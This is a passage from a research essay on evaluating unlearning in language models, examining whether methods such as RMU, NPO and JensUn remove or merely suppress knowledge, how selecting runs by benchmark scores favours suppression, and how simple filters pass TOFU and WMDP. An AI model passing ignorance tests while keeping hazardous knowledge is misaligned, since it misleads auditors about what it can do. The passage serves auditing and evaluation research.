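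The long training may have removed the knowledge, or it may have reinforced the "No idea" reply so strongly that 600 steps of retraining couldn't undo it. The accuracy scores fit both explanations because a wrong answer and another "No idea" both count as incorrect. A forced-choice test after retraining would help distinguish them, as would Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some of the forgotten facts. Singh and colleagues did not test retraining on the forget set because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have that data. That is reasonable for a study of accidental relearning, but it excludes the test most likely to reveal hidden knowledge.

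The claim that JensUn removes knowledge still rests on its developers' own tests, since the other recovery studies described above tested different unlearning methods. Even so, the JensUn results and the birthday results together are a serious reason not to assume that an output-targeting loss can only suppress knowledge.

### Detecting that a model has been unlearned

Another kind of test looks for signs of the unlearning itself. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026) trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its original by the text each writes. The classifiers succeeded, and NPO was easier to detect than RMU.

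This comparison can't show whether unlearning failed, because even perfect unlearning would change the model's answers about the forget set, and a classifier could learn to recognize that change. To find out whether a trace is a defect, one would have to check whether the classifier separates the unlearned model from reference models never trained on the forget set better than it separates two such references from each other.

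Prompts unrelated to the forget set are more informative about side effects. A reference model never trained on the forget set should answer them much as the original model does, so a clear difference between the unlearned model's answers and the original's suggests that unlearning changed how the model writes in general. That would fit the damage NPO often does to fluency. The difference doesn't indicate how much of the targeted knowledge remains.

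A fainter trace also doesn't mean that more knowledge is gone. RMU is harder to detect than NPO, yet Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy from their RMU models on facts from the original training. RMU scrambles activations mainly on the targeted topics, so most of the model's other answers can stay the same. A model that could perfectly detect when a prompt was about the forget set would show no trace on unrelated prompts, even if it had kept every fact.

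## How benchmark scores select for suppression without intent to deceive

Before publishing an unlearned model, a developer usually trains several with different losses, unlearning strengths and stopping points, and keeps the one with the lowest forget-set score among those that still do well on other tests. This ordinary practice can favour suppression even if everyone involved wants the knowledge gone.

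### Choosing among training runs

Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option test because it knows the answers to about 53% of the questions and guesses the rest. One training run removes half of that knowledge, and the model then scores 45%. Another run teaches the original model to recognize the topic and guess on 95% of the questions, but removes none of the knowledge. This second model scores 27%, so a developer who compares the scores will choose it.

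Choosing runs by score favours whatever lowers the score with the least damage to the model's other abilities. That could be removal, since a run that removed all the knowledge would score about 25%. But suppression probably often does less damage, because it can leave most of the weights unchanged, while removing virology knowledge might also damage the general biology knowledge that MMLU tests.

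The JensUn results show how choosing a stopping point by benchmark scores can select for suppression. A model trained to unlearn for 200 steps did slightly better on the usual criteria than one trained for 2,000 steps, but it regained much more of its accuracy after retraining on unrelated questions.

Methods like RMU depend on this kind of search. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most combinations of RMU's settings either left the model unaffected or seriously harmed it. It chose the layer and the length of training by grid search, which tries every combination of the listed values. *Beyond Forgetting*, which studied RMU-type methods, searched over weights for the retain loss and kept the combinations that did best on MMLU and WMDP, the same tests it used to report its results.

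Other papers choose when to stop training by score or let the training data overlap with the test. *KUDA* (2026) lists how long each training run lasted and which intermediate version performed best in its own evaluation. *EvoMU* (2026) uses WMDP's biology questions both as the forget set and as the test, measuring forgetting by the drop in accuracy.

RMU doesn't train on the WMDP questions, and choosing its settings by WMDP accuracy can't teach the model much about them. Picking the best of 27 runs, for example, conveys at most $\log_2 27 \approx 4.8$ bits, far too little to encode the answers to more than a thousand questions. But the choice can still favour one kind of solution over another, and fresh questions in the same format won't reveal this because a model that detects the topic will fail them too.

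### A ranking that puts ignorance near the bottom

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods at forgetting 20 of TOFU's invented authors, using a version of Llama with a billion parameters. They allowed each method 27 tuning trials and computed three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Forgetting** combines four measures of how well the model still reproduces or prefers the right answers. Higher values mean less sign of knowledge.
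- **Utility** combines TOFU's measure of general performance with the fluency of the model's replies about the forgotten authors.
- **Privacy** measures how closely the model resembles a never-trained reference when an outsider tries to tell from its probabilities whether the forget set was in the training data.

They picked each method's best run by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either score is low. They left privacy out of this choice because developers rarely have a reference model. These are the scores of some of the chosen models. The fifth column applies the same harmonic mean to the published scores:

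| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Forgetting and utility combined | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained reference | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

GradDiff ranks first of the eight methods when the score covers only forgetting and utility, and last when it also includes privacy. The never-trained reference scores 0.47 without privacy, which would place it behind six of the eight methods. (The paper's version of this ranking lists the reference at 0.58, but that is its score with privacy included.) If one of GradDiff's 27 runs had produced a perfect copy of the reference, the tuning rule would have discarded it for a model that behaves very differently.

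These results show that ordinary tuning can select a model that looks more ignorant than one that never saw the data, but not that the selected models kept the knowledge. A forgetting score of 0.97 could also come from removing the knowledge or damaging the model in general.

Tuning also affects which methods appear to make progress. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) blended each unlearned model's weights with the original's until the models did about equally well on the data they were meant to retain, then compared how much each had forgotten. With proper tuning, older variants of gradient ascent showed the potential to beat many newer methods.

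### Benchmarks that a filter can pass

Similar selection happens between research groups, since methods with good scores are easier to publish and become the ones that later work has to beat. Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which "better unlearning" comes to mean suppressing outputs more reliably on the benchmark's prompts. They argue that this happens but do not count how often it has.

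In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their models on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Several papers tested unlearning only on WMDP, although the developers of these benchmarks had warned against relying on them too heavily.

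Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter for TOFU that leaves the model unchanged, to show how little a good score can require. The filter searches each question and answer for the name of a forget-set author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." On the largest forget set, it blocked 99.7% of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others. It would fail TOFU's original comparison with a reference model never trained on the forget set, but it scores almost perfectly if researchers count only abstentions and correct answers.

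For WMDP, a classifier was trained on half the benchmark questions to separate hazardous ones from MMLU's, then used to screen the other half. With this filter, the model scored 31.7% on the biology questions and 54.1% on MMLU, compared with cited scores of 31.2% and 57.1% for RMU, the standard unlearning method. The filter did worse than RMU on cybersecurity, but on biology it scored about the same even though the underlying model had lost no knowledge.

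Researchers can build such a filter by accident. ECO trains a classifier to recognize forget-set questions, then distorts those questions before they reach the model. The first version of its paper trained the WMDP classifier on the test questions. The testing software puts a sentence naming the subject before every question, and many MMLU subject names contain "college". Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to detect this word. When they removed the sentence, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between the two classes.

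On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues also put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. A reference model never trained on the forgotten author invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only, "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO answered both correctly. Across the retained authors, the refusal-trained model and ECO both did much worse when the questions were paired than when the same questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent's performance changed less, but it started lower.

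The whole prompt apparently determined whether the refusal-trained model refused, since a missing fact would affect only one of the two answers. This supports the idea that refusal training teaches a model to detect the topic, but the failure on the retained question doesn't show whether the fact about the other author is still in the weights.

On WMDP, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" in each of the MMLU questions, which RMU models are supposed to keep answering. This should make the questions slightly easier, and the original Zephyr's accuracy generally did improve, but the RMU model's fell to near chance. A benchmark that tests the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept in separate questions can't detect this fault, so developers who tune on it have no reason to choose settings that avoid the fault.

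### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures track knowledge. They trained 60 models on TOFU, 30 with the facts about the 20 authors and 30 without. The first group saw those facts as the original questions and answers, as reworded answers or as biographies. Some models in the second group saw false answers or celebrity biographies instead, so that a measure couldn't separate the groups by format alone. Each measure's AUC shows how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance.

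They then put about 400 unlearned models through two stress tests. For each measure, they considered only models that the measure had counted as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20% of their utility. One stress test compressed the weights to four bits each, which can't add knowledge. If the measure's score $m$ rises afterwards, it had missed something, and its robustness is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\ 1\right)$$

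(The paper's text swaps "before" and "after", which would give a measure a higher score for failing to detect knowledge.) The other stress test retrained the unlearned models on the forget set, along with a reference model that had never been trained on it. Robustness is the reference's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, again capped at 1.

| Measure | AUC | Robustness to compression | Robustness to retraining |
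|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Privacy attack based on the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength measures how much of the reference answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, the score is 0.8. Extraction strength performed best overall here, and Wang and colleagues also found it the most reliable of five measures under attacks such as retraining.

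The AUC describes models that had not undergone unlearning, so nothing had trained those with the facts to suppress them. The truth ratio was the best measure for separating models with the facts from models without them, but it had one of the lowest scores for robustness to retraining. A measure can thus track knowledge closely in ordinary models and become much less reliable after unlearning, as the incidental Goodhart effect predicts. All these models were small and had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the figures may differ for knowledge from the original training.

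Extraction strength may do well because supplying the start of an answer gets past a refusal. But it overlaps with the losses of gradient ascent and NPO, which lower the probability of the same tokens it measures. Dorna and colleagues also chose their runs using a forgetting score that included extraction strength as one of its four measures, and even a good measure becomes weaker evidence once developers use it to choose a model.

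### When suppression is the goal

Sometimes a developer only needs the model not to disclose something. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may want it to stop giving out a person's home address. The chatbot's refusal rate on a wide range of realistic questions measures what the company wants. A reference model never trained on the forget set might even do worse, because it could have learned the address from another document. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often enough. They object only to using overlap scores or refusal rates alone as evidence that training on the forget set no longer influences the model.

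Ren and colleagues likewise suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may require removal. Whether suppression is enough also depends on who has access to the model. If anyone can download the weights and retrain them, a high refusal rate offers little protection.

Labeling methods by their intention makes it easy to confuse removal with suppression. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as a removal method, though they question whether it removes anything, and classify other losses that lower the probability of correct answers as suppression. Their formal definition of unlearning also compares only the output distributions of the unlearned model and the reference model. By that standard, the imitation model from the Korean experiment would count as almost perfectly unlearned.

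### What an auditor can do

An auditor who wants to know whether knowledge is gone should ask which loss the developer used, and which tests guided the choice of method, settings and stopping point. A pass on any test that overlaps with either deserves less weight. This rule is an inference from the overlap between losses and tests, as is this table:

| What the developer trained or selected on | Passes to discount | More informative tests |
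|---|---|---|
| Low probability of reference answers | Answer probability, word overlap, extraction strength | Rewordings, multi-hop questions, retraining on unrelated text |
| "I don't know" replies | Refusal rate, word overlap | Forced choice, replacing the "I don't know" option |
| Scrambled activations | Probes on the altered layers | Cancelling the added vector, retraining on unrelated text |
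| A reward from an automatic detector | That detector and similar ones | Forced choice, a different judge on new kinds of question |
| WMDP accuracy, used to choose settings | WMDP and similar multiple-choice questions | Open questions, retraining on independent facts |

When a developer tunes a model against an ignorance test, passing the test becomes weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. But if the model still answers correctly, that is good evidence that it has the knowledge.

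Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back some questions in formats developers haven't seen, and that papers state what an attacker can do, such as retrain the model. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to name a reference model whenever they claim unlearning. If retraining from scratch is too expensive, the reference could be the last version of the model before it was trained on the forget set. They also recommend testing for abilities the forget set may have taught, and comparing how the unlearned model and the reference respond to further training. Dorna and colleagues suggest keeping stress tests such as retraining and compression for a final audit, because they require computing power and access to the weights.

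The auditor should therefore hold back a whole kind of test as well as a set of questions, though none of these papers proposes this. If the developer uses the audit result to choose the next model, that kind of test becomes part of the selection process, and the next audit needs a different kind.

An auditor could also ask for the models that the developer rejected and run the same held-out test on them. If the published model regains the knowledge faster than rejected models with similar utility, choosing by score has probably favoured suppression. This comparison doesn't require a reference model that was never trained on the knowledge, and developers who keep their intermediate models could run it themselves.
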